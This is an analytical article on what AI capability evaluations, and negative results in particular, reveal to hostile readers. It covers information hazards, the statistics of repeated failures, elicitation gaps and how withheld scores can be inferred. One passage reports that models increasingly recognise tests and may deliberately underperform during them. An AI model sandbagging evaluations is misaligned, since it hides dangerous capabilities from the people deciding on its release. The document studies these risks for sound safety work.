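# What published AI capability evaluations reveal to adversaries, including results that show what a model cannot do

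## Capability evaluations, the reports on them and their hostile readers

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. Developers, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests in fields where a model's help could do serious harm, chiefly biology, chemistry and cyber attack, and publish many of the results. The tests matter because developers base decisions on them. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) counted twelve developers with published safety policies in April 2026. Nearly all of those policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will restrict release or add safeguards against misuse (refusal training, filters and access limits).

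*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued early on that policymakers and developers would need these tests to make responsible decisions about training, release and security. It also listed ways in which publishing the results could go wrong, since a regulator and a person planning an attack can read the same document. Most of that worry concerns reports that a model can do something dangerous. A negative result is one that fails to show a capability or shows less of it than a stated threshold. An inability claim is the conclusion, drawn from negative results, that a model lacks the capability altogether. Both show where the limits of current models lie, which may be useful to a reader with bad intentions, even though they look safe compared with reports of dangerous capabilities.

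### Three forms of evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts biology evaluations by method into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. Zhang finds much the same division in tests for other weapons and cyberattacks.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually marked automatically, that evaluators give to every model in the same form. LAB-Bench, for instance, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on ordinary biological research, some of which require interpreting a scientific figure. The result is a percentage that is easy to repeat and compare, but Zhang notes that it captures little of the back-and-forth of a real project.

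In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and adapt as they go. In a harmless version, a pastry chef might spend two days trying to get a model to produce a croissant recipe that works in a badly equipped kitchen. She would press it on vague answers and follow up promising ones. She would then write a judgement with some examples, and another chef might well have reached a different judgement.

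An uplift study compares how well people do a task with an AI model and without it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm over what conventional tools already allow. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) applied the design to a harmless task. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to program a robot dog to fetch beach balls. The team with Claude got more done in about half the time, and only that team made substantial progress towards a robot that fetched the ball autonomously. With only eight people in two teams, the study illustrates the method but gives little basis for estimating the size of the uplift.

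The same project produced a negative result. Before the trial, the staff checked whether the model, Claude Opus 4.1, could do the tasks without human help. It could not, and Anthropic reported that it got stuck working out how to connect to the robot.

How much a failed test reveals about a model depends on how hard the evaluators tried to bring out its best performance. They do this through prompting, tools and extra training, together called elicitation, and a model that fails with a bare prompt may succeed with better tools. A refusal does not show inability either. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the work plan of an international group of evaluators, distinguishes capability evaluations from safeguard evaluations, which test whether the controls on a model hold. Passing a safeguard evaluation is not evidence that the underlying model lacks the skill.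 According to the Frontier Model Forum, evaluators in biology often test a model before the developer has put its safeguards in place. Many published scores therefore describe a version of the model that the public cannot use.

### Who runs the tests and what they publish

Shevlane and colleagues distinguish testing by the developer, research by outsiders given access by the developer, and independent audits of whether a model is safe to release. Developers produce much of what reaches the public. The Frontier Model Forum has compiled a list, which it says is incomplete, of 18 public documents from 2023 and 2024 that report or mention biological evaluations. Nine came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The others came from academics, research organisations such as RAND and SecureBio, and the British and American government institutes for AI safety. NTI's group, which also includes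 evaluators from China and the European Union, says that methods have developed in parallel with little technical exchange.

Outside evaluators may see much more than they publish. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists four kinds of non-public information that a developer can give them: its training data, its deployment plans, its internal test results and its safety measures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes pilot assessments that METR, a research nonprofit, ran from inside developers, in which the evaluators shared their full private findings with the developer's staff before publishing anything.

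The main public document is the model report, also called a system card or model card. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes these reports as public documentation of a developer's safety testing for a newly deployed model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model from Meta, is a fairly plain example. Its chapter on chemistry and biology has a grid that matches broad skills, such as knowledge and experimental design, with three kinds of test: public benchmarks, private tests of skills with both good and bad uses, and private tests of high-risk skills. The grid lists the private tests by name. The summary gives a negative result of a kind, that the model performed at or below the level of three other openly available models. This result is only a comparison, and it would also hold if all four models were dangerous.

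Fuller reports may also describe the participants in an uplift study, compare the model with human experts, print a sample question, admit the limits of the method and give an overall level of risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* classifies all of these as generally suitable for the public. Some reports also sketch a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. Outsiders still complain that they get too little information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard with 28 criteria, was created because evaluation reports often lack what third parties need to judge the quality of a test.

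Plain statements that a model cannot do something seem to be getting rarer for the most capable models, at least in biology. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices. Claims that models cannot help better-equipped users are also becoming rarer. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

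### Information hazards in a model report

Most of the vocabulary for these risks comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes, and three of the forms fit model reports well.

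A data hazard is a risk posed by specific information, such as a detailed blueprint. The closest equivalent in a model report is a dangerous sample question printed with its full correct answer.

An idea hazard can arise without detailed information, because a general idea may be enough to guide a well-prepared person. Bostrom adds that merely showing something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. A model report could create this hazard in a single sentence by disclosing that the model completed a certain kind of task once evaluators gave it a certain kind of tool.

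An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to something, even if it is already known. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways of doing harm, so anyone who points to the promising areas shortens an adversary's search. In a historical case given by Lewis, Millett and colleagues in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own programme. The table of topics in a model report creates the same kind of hazard whether the model passed or failed, since every row shows something that specialists thought worth testing. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which presents a benchmark of biological skills, acknowledges that publishing such evaluations carries attention hazard but judges that the benefits outweigh it.

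Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so it excludes a false claim that a model cannot do something. Such a claim may be false because the evaluators did not draw out the model's full ability. If a criminal believes it and gives up on a tool that would have worked, everyone else benefits, although the claim may also do harm by reassuring people who ought to be adding safeguards. An accurate claim helps him plan, so the better the evaluation, the more a hostile reader can learn from its negative results.

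Shevlane and colleagues came at the subject from the practice of testing and found four kinds of hazardous material in it:

- **Results** could demonstrate a new offensive technology and so draw investment into weapons or cyber programmes.
- **Datasets** for testing a dangerous skill could serve other people as training material for the same skill.
- **Elicitation techniques** could help a bad actor get dangerous performance out of similar models. The paper urges particular caution where a technique took creativity, expert knowledge or long experiment to find.
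- **Trained models** are a hazard where evaluators make a model dangerous on purpose in order to study it, above all if doing so took original research and not just known methods.

They worry that results can prove something is possible. They repeat a remark about the 1940s, that the most valuable secret of the nuclear bomb was that it could be built. Knowing that something cannot be done yet may also be valuable, but this gets much less discussion. A reader of Anthropic's note on the robot dog, for example, would have learned not to leave the whole job to Claude Opus 4.1, and one step to assign to a person.

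A success is more conclusive than a failure because it shows that the task can be done. A failure shows only that particular testers did not manage it with a particular model and a given amount of effort. The next model may do better, as Anthropic's newer models did with the robot.

### Four hostile readers

How much a published result gives away depends on what its reader could have found out anyway. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) uses the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where an attacker would get the knowledge even without publication, for instance by discovering it himself or hearing it from other attackers. On that paper's account, publication therefore most helps people of middling ability, who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it.

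Developers are often vague about which attackers they have in mind. In Zhang's survey, one company, Magic, describes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Others write only "terrorists" or "well-resourced", and three of the twelve policies describe no attacker at all. The same model can pose very different risks depending on who uses it, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* stresses, because a novice, a trained expert, an organisation and a state start with different skills, money and equipment. It is useful to distinguish four kinds of reader when assessing what a report reveals. The sources contain some information about each reader's means, and the rest of what follows is inferred from it.

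**The lone novice** can do little more than ask a model questions to find out what it can do. If its safeguards make it refuse, he learns nothing about its ability. When it does answer, he lacks the training to tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and test, may let him avoid refusals, but he is no better at judging their answers. An expert assessment in a model report gives him the judgement he cannot make himself.

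**The skilled group** can mark the answers itself. With an open-weight model, it can also remove the safeguards and test in private, since the developer cannot see what happens to a downloaded copy. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by six months to a year, which would mean that such a group can often work out roughly what the best closed models could do a year ago. On one biology test in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model. The group cannot easily test the newest closed model without its safeguards, but model reports often describe what it can do in that state.

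**The state programme** has scientists, laboratories and computing power, and could write its own benchmarks and run its own uplift studies. Lewis and colleagues argue that highly sophisticated bad actors probably know the easily discovered hazards already, or will find them unaided. On that view, a state would learn little from a report about a publicly available model. It could learn more from a report about a model it cannot test itself. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of concerns about cyber attack, and a state without access to such a model would have to rely on published results or espionage.

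**The rival developer** is hostile only commercially, but it is probably the best equipped of the four to use a report. It has its own evaluation teams and models, and it can test a competitor's products once they are on sale. It cannot test them before release or see how the competitor elicited their best performance. Shevlane and colleagues fear that learning such things early would increase the competitive pressure to cut corners on safety.

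The idea of a middle band may need some adjustment for negative results. A novice often gains little from reading about a new attack method, because using it takes skill, but needs hardly any skill to act on a finding that a tool will not help.

### The state of the evidence

Most claims about what adversaries learn from capability evaluations rest on argument. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published study that measures what adversaries gain from reading these evaluations, including those with negative results. Uplift studies measure only what people gain from using a model. The Frontier Model Forum based its guidelines on expert discussions and expects to revise them as research on information and attention hazards comes in. *ABC-Bench* concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks, but this is the judgement of the people who built the benchmark. Lewis and colleagues offer real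 cases, but these concern biological research and public alarm about weapons, and none involves a report on an AI model.

Researchers could run such a study with a harmless task like the robot dog. They could give several teams the same AI models and show half of the teams an accurate account of the steps at which those models fail. The difference in hours spent would be a first estimate of how much time a published limit saves people already working on a project. It would be less informative about people who read about the limit and decide not to start.

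## What a negative result is and how much it proves

Some published negative results give good grounds for thinking that a model cannot do something, while others give almost none. Regulators and would-be attackers have the same difficulty telling the strong results from the weak ones.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), a paper on how developers might argue that a system is safe, describes an inability argument as one that holds even when nobody tries to prevent the system from doing the task, which is a high standard. Occasionally a model's design is enough to prove inability. In the paper's trivial example, the architecture and training data of GPT-2, an early language model, show that it cannot process audio. For current general-purpose models, the argument nearly always has to rely on tests.

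### Five statements that are easy to confuse

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could guide a beginner through making croissants, and has set a capability threshold for that skill. Its model report might contain any of these sentences:

1. The model scored 41% on our pastry test, against a threshold of 70%.
2. Beginners who used the model did not make significantly more good croissants than beginners who worked without it.
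3. The model has not crossed our croissant threshold.
4. The model refused when users asked it for a croissant recipe.
5. We cannot rule out that the model would help a beginner make croissants.

A score below a threshold is the most direct evidence that a model lacks an ability, because it measures the model's own performance. How strong that evidence is depends on how closely the test matches the real skill. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that evaluators cannot observe whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, but they can observe whether the model helps with a multiple-choice test on a related subject. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* breaks the reasoning into four steps. Evaluators choose a measure of risk, build a safer proxy task, try to bring out the model's best performance on it, and extrapolate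 from the proxy to the risk. If they make a mistake at any step, a model can score low and still have the real ability.

A negative result is also stronger evidence the further the score falls below the threshold. *Safety Cases* (2024), which surveys ways to justify the safety of AI systems, argues that inability arguments need a large margin because better tools may make a model more capable after its release. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers its own template for such arguments good for systems of low capability and thinks confidence should fall as results approach the threshold. A score of 41% against a threshold of 70% is therefore much better evidence of inability than a score of 68%.

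The sentence about beginners comes from an uplift study, and "not significantly more" means only that chance could easily account for the difference between the groups. A very small trial will usually give that result whatever the model can do. Vaccaro and colleagues instead recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, such as a fivefold improvement, and then check whether the data rule it out. They also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting such an effect, since missing a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. But a trial that passes an equivalence test does support a narrower claim about how much the model helps a certain kind of user.

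When a developer declares that a model has not crossed a threshold, it is reporting a decision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that thresholds can be fairly abstract, which makes it hard to determine whether a model has definitively reached one. Two developers could look at the same scores and decide differently. The declaration is only as good as the results behind it as evidence that the model lacks a capability, and a reader who cannot see those results has to trust the developer's judgment.

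A refusal gives no support at all, since an inability argument has to hold with the safeguards off.

Of the five, "We cannot rule it out" comes closest to implying that the model has the ability, but it does not assert that. A developer might write it because the model did alarmingly well, or because the tests were too weak to settle the question. An attacker who takes it as confirmation that the model works is inferring more than the evaluators found.

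### How many failures it takes

Suppose a model attempts a task *n* times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the highest success rate at which this probability is still at least 5%. That bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is reasonably large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

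Doctors have used this "rule of three" for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, aimed it at surgeons who reported series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can claim a death rate below about 3%, which is a good deal less comforting than zero. For a model that fails every attempt, the exact bounds are:

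| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Thirty failures in thirty attempts still allow a success rate of about 10%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined the size of eight common test suites, and its calculations match the last two rows. The largest suite had 2,100 items, enough to rule out a success rate of 1% but not 0.1%.

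Whether a 1% success rate matters depends on the user. Someone who can recognise a correct answer and can ask 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one. A novice who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones gets little from the same model.

The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they seldom are. Test writers often produce many questions from a few templates, and a model that fails one question will probably fail others from the same template. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of questions per template and ρ is the correlation between results on questions that share a template. With 25 questions per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Five hundred questions then carry roughly as much information as 147 independent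 ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation, but clustering always makes an unbroken run of failures weaker evidence of inability.

Expert red-teaming suffers more from the same problem. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each building on the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count. If a pastry chef spends two days with a model and gets no usable recipe, the session may provide many insights, but with *n* equal to 1 the formula gives an upper bound of 95%. For the session to count for more, there must be evidence that an expert of this kind usually finds an ability when it is there.

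In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn the problem into a formal test. They choose a safety threshold *p*₀, run *n* independent trials, count *k* successes, and ask when the results justify concluding that the true success rate is below *p*₀. The one-sided test assumes at the outset that the model has the capability at that rate or above, so the burden of proof falls on whoever claims inability. The test can still support that claim after an isolated success if there are enough failures.

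A test of this kind can also fail a harmless model. With a threshold of 10%, for example, 29 straight failures are enough to claim inability, but a model with a true success rate of 1% would succeed at least once in 29 attempts about a quarter of the time. Making 61 attempts and allowing up to two successes keeps both kinds of error below 5%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reduce the number of trials with a sequential test, which checks the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough. The method, which *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) traces to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, compares how well two candidate success rates fit the results so far. If the candidates are 10% and 1%, it could stop after 31 straight failures. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the model truly lacks the capability.

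Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing many capabilities at once, since a developer that makes ten inability claims has ten chances to be wrong. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of claims. For ten claims at the 1% threshold, each capability then requires 528 straight failures instead of 299. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend lenient corrections in uplift studies, where strict ones can hide real risks. The two recommendations are compatible because the tests start from opposite assumptions. An uplift study normally assumes that the model gives no help, so a strict correction makes it harder to show that the model does help. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi assume that the model is capable, so their correction requires more evidence before a developer can claim inability.

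Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting negative findings were statistically underpowered for the thresholds implied by their policy claims. The tests were too small to support those claims, but the models may still have lacked the capabilities. This conclusion also depends on how a policy claim is converted into a success rate. Someone who thought a rate was dangerous only at 20% or above would need far fewer trials than someone who worried about 1%.

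### What one failed test does to a reader's estimate

The 3/*n* bound leaves out what a reader knew before the test. Most readers know something. They may have used the previous model or seen how a competitor's model did on similar tasks. They can use Bayes' rule to combine that knowledge with a new result.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a model has a certain capability. The evaluators' test detects the capability 70% of the time when it is present and never gives a false positive. Out of 100 such models, 40 would have the capability, and the test would miss 12 of them. The 60 models without it would all fail. So 12 of the 72 failures would come from capable models, and if the model fails, the reader's estimate should drop from 40% to about 17%.

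That is a real change, but one in six is still a high probability for a dangerous capability. If the test detected the capability 95% of the time, it would miss only 2 of the 40 capable models, and the estimate would fall to 2 in 62, or about 3%. The published result could read "the model failed" in both cases.

The reader's starting estimate matters just as much. With the weaker test, a reader who started at 10% would reach the same 3%, and one who started at 80% would still be at about 55%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that have not happened yet, recommends openly including background knowledge in the calculation. It warns that supposedly neutral starting estimates can conflict with each other, and that deliberately cautious ones can backfire when people use the results in later decisions.

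Running the test again helps only if the second run could succeed where the first one failed. Two independent failures on the 70% test would lower the estimate from 40% to just under 6%. But if the first run failed because the evaluators didn't give the model a tool it needed, the second will fail for the same reason, and the estimate should stay near one in six.

The assumption of no false positives matters less here. If the test wrongly credited 10% of incapable models with the skill, a failure would leave the estimate at 18% instead of 17%. Kaur shows that false positives become important when they are nearly as common as true positives. If a procedure draws harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failure to draw it cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the procedure draws harmful output from 85% of acceptable models instead of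 10%, a failure cuts those odds by only a third.

To interpret a negative result, a reader needs the detection rate, which evaluators can estimate with a positive control. They run the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability and record how often they find it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely construct such reference models but almost never report the resulting rate. Without that rate, a reader can tell which way a failure should move the estimate but not how far.

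### A trial with no significant difference

The largest published trial of novices in a biology laboratory shows how easily readers can conclude too much from a negative result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned 77 participants to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. In the summer of 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions working without guidance on five tasks that together model a virology workflow with both beneficial and harmful uses.

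The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, so those filters cannot explain the outcome. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

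The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They acknowledge the trial was underpowered.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. On the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models did better on 21 of them.

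After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis. They estimated that success on a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times as likely with a model as without, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of at least some benefit was about 86%. Because they chose this analysis after the fact, it deserves less weight than the one they had registered.

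A reader may conclude that using these models in this way did not improve novices' prospects fivefold, the example Vaccaro and colleagues use, because an effect that large lies well outside both intervals. A doubling lies inside both, so "no significant difference" does not rule it out. Whether the trial is reassuring therefore depends on which of those effects the reader is worried about.

The trial measured what novices got out of the models, so it does not show that the models lacked the relevant knowledge. Of the people with access, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine, even though much of the work was visual. Participants who used the models more did not do better, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that getting good answers may take more skill than the participants picked up in four hours. They also warn against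 treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, and it provides little evidence about trained scientists or later models.

The few novices who finished also did not prove that a novice could carry out such a project alone, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to join the tasks into one continuous project. The trial may make these novices seem closer to completing a full project than they were. It may also understate how much a model could help a skilled user.

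### Failures that come from the test

The novices had difficulty getting useful answers, and weak elicitation also produces false negatives in tests without human participants. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from an earlier generation of models. In one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a certain class of software flaws. Another team then gave the same model new scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The first score had greatly understated what the model could do.

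More recent evidence concerns computing power. Evaluators usually cap how many tokens (short pieces of text) a language model may read and write on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these caps to between ten and a thousand times the usual level, covering up to 12 models and seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and cyber attack. They also let models summarise their earlier work when it grew too long and submit further answers after a first attempt. They kept these methods deliberately simple, so a determined user could achieve at least these results.

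AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an account of the same programme of work, reports that raising the token budget from one million to ten million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of ten million tokens or more. AISI also estimated how long a cyber task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, for a leading model to complete it 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

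Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap cuts off the hardest ones first. AISI tested models on a simulated cyber attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and none succeeded until the budget reached 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million could have run it hundreds of times and recorded only failures. The 3/*n* bound would then have been correct for the success rate at 10 million tokens, but no guide to the rate at 30 million.

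Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so an evaluator who keeps the budget fixed will underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI finds that extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent. Models in the cyber tests were also told when they had succeeded, which a real attacker would not always know. A low score in biology, where checking an answer can take weeks in a laboratory, may therefore understate a model's ability less than a low score in cyber attack does.

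Models may also contribute to false negatives. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test, even a positive control can mislead, because the reference model may not do the same. An evaluation that detects a capability 95% of the time in the reference model could detect it much less often in the model being evaluated.

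Barnett and Thiergart conclude from problems like these that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do, whereas Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as something that produces one. The disagreement is smaller when the worry is human misuse. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators then need to consider only what people can get a model to do, and that they could in principle establish an upper bound by being better at this than any attacker. Evaluators often have advantages, such as versions of the model without safety training and the freedom to train it further for the task. They can probably outdo an amateur, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that they could match a state. A sensible claim that a model cannot do something would therefore name the kind of user it applies to.

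*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that does not say how the evaluators elicited the performance is only a claim about a testing configuration. For a failure to show more than that, a report has to state which version of the model the evaluators tested, whether its safeguards were off, what tools and extra training it had, how many tokens it could use and how many attempts it got. Kaur would add what counted as one trial and how often the same procedure succeeded on a model known to be capable. Some of this information could also help an attacker, which makes it harder to decide how much to publish.

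McFadyen and colleagues propose that evaluators report performance across a range of budgets instead of a single score. If performance is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has levelled off well below the threshold, the failure is much better evidence that the model lacks the capability, at least with that set of tools. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking where a model stops improving with more computing power.

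## What readers can infer from combined results, omissions and redactions

Most model reports contain more than one result. A report may give an overall verdict, describe the model's errors, list scores on related tests and leave some passages out. A careful reader can sometimes infer a result the developer withheld by combining what the report includes with what it omits.

### What a verdict gives away and what detail adds

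Suppose making croissants has five necessary steps: mixing the dough, folding in the butter, shaping, proving and baking. A model can either guide a beginner through each step or not, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible patterns of success and failure. The beginner ends up with croissants in only one of them, where the model succeeds at every step.

"The model fails the task" rules out that one pattern and leaves 31. "It fails only at step four" leaves one. Information theory measures the difference in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If all 32 patterns are equally likely at the outset, the verdict is worth log₂(32/31), or about 0.05 bits, and the detailed sentence is worth log₂(32), or 5 bits. Other things a report might plausibly say fall in between:

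| Statement | Patterns left | Information |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails the task | 31 | 0.05 bits |
| It fails at step four (nothing about the other steps) | 16 | 1 bit |
| It completes four of the five steps | 5 | 2.7 bits |
| It completes steps one to three and fails at step four, where the test ends | 2 | 4 bits |
| It fails only at step four | 1 | 5 bits |

Readers do not usually think all the patterns are equally likely. A reader who expected the model to have an independent 90% chance of passing each step would have given it a 59% chance of completing the whole task. Learning only that the model failed gives that reader 1.3 bits of information, while the detailed sentence gives 3.9. The failure of a model that people thought was strong is therefore fairly informative even without detail, though the detailed sentence provides three times as much information.

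Test errors reduce all of these figures. If each step's result were wrong one time in ten, the five results together would provide about 2.7 bits instead of 5. Bits also measure only how far a statement narrows the possibilities, not how useful it is to a particular reader. "It fails only at shaping" and "it fails only at baking" each provide 5 bits, but one would matter much more than the other to a baker with a good oven and clumsy hands.

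The most detailed thing an evaluator can publish is a transcript, the full record of how a model attempted a task. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) measured how much transcripts reveal beyond scores. The researchers selected test questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. They used only transcripts in which a newer model also answered correctly, so its score on those questions was perfect and uninformative. An AI judge compared these transcripts with those of older models of known ability, and the researchers used the comparisons to predict how the newer model would do on harder questions.

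These predictions had 5.3 times less squared error for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 than assuming that each new model was as able as the average older one. The tests covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, removing either the model's reasoning or its tool use from the transcripts nearly quadrupled the error.

So a transcript of a success can help a reader estimate where the model will start to fail. Doing this well takes a lot of material, because the predictions tended to improve with more questions and more reference models, but a model report normally prints a few excerpts at most. In mathematics and science, the method also did no better than the simple assumption in four of the ten periods tested. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A reader who used the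 method on a new kind of model could easily underestimate it too.

### Easier and harder tasks

If a model fails an easy task, readers can infer that it would also fail a harder one only if the harder task requires the same skill. For example, croissants start with dough, so a model that cannot explain how to make plain dough will not be able to teach a beginner to make croissants. It might still give a perfect recipe for a soufflé, which needs no dough, even if most cooks find soufflés harder to make.

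How much a reader can infer from one result depends on whether the five steps build on each other. If each step requires the skill tested in the one before, only six patterns of success and failure are possible, because the model succeeds up to some point and fails at every later step. Learning that the model fails at step two then leaves two patterns, success at step one alone or at no step. If the skills are unrelated, the same result leaves 16 possible patterns, so a reader who wrongly assumes that the steps build on each other will rule out 14 patterns that are still possible.

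Even when the skills build on each other, failing an easier task because the token budget was too small is weak evidence about whether a model can do the harder one.

Readers also need to tell which tasks are hard for a model, and they can partly do this from a description of the task. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, collected 2,290 published test results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They described each test without giving its name or any scores, and asked other models to predict the result. On results from 2025, GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 14.8 points out of 100, compared with 23.0 for guessing the overall mean every time. Seven doctoral students, who made 140 predictions in total, were off by an average of 19.6 points.

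GPT-5 was better at judging relative difficulty. Given two parts of the same benchmark, it picked the one with the higher score much more often than chance, and more reliably when the scores were far apart. Readers can therefore roughly estimate a withheld score if the developer describes the test. But the average error was 15 points, so such an estimate could seldom show whether a model is above or below a capability threshold unless the model is far from it. The study's breakdown by subject also has no category for weapons or cyber attack.

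### Scores that predict other scores

A reader who knows some of a model's scores can estimate the rest, because two skills can be correlated across models even if neither depends on the other. For example, models that do well at competition mathematics tend to do well at programming.

The most thorough study of inferring missing scores from published ones is *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026). It gathered published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, mostly from the developers' own materials. Only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. Its method, BenchPress, estimates a missing score from the model's general performance and the benchmark's typical scores, then adds a correction based on two hidden factors estimated from all the known scores.

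Two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models on benchmarks that all the models had taken. One factor is roughly general ability. The other separates models that are relatively better at coding and long documents from those that are relatively better at competition mathematics and web search.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known scores and predicted them, half of the predictions were within 4.6 points. They also predicted scores for newly released models, a harder task, using only data on older models and a few of the new model's own scores. Across 27 such models, the typical error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These three figures somewhat understate the error because they count each known score as a prediction with no error.

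Readers may not need a special method to estimate missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models, with the real names of the models and the benchmark, and its predictions were typically off by 3.5 points. Without the names, they were typically off by 4.7. Some of that difference may come from scores GPT-5.5 had seen in training, but an ordinary reader using a chatbot would benefit from that training too.

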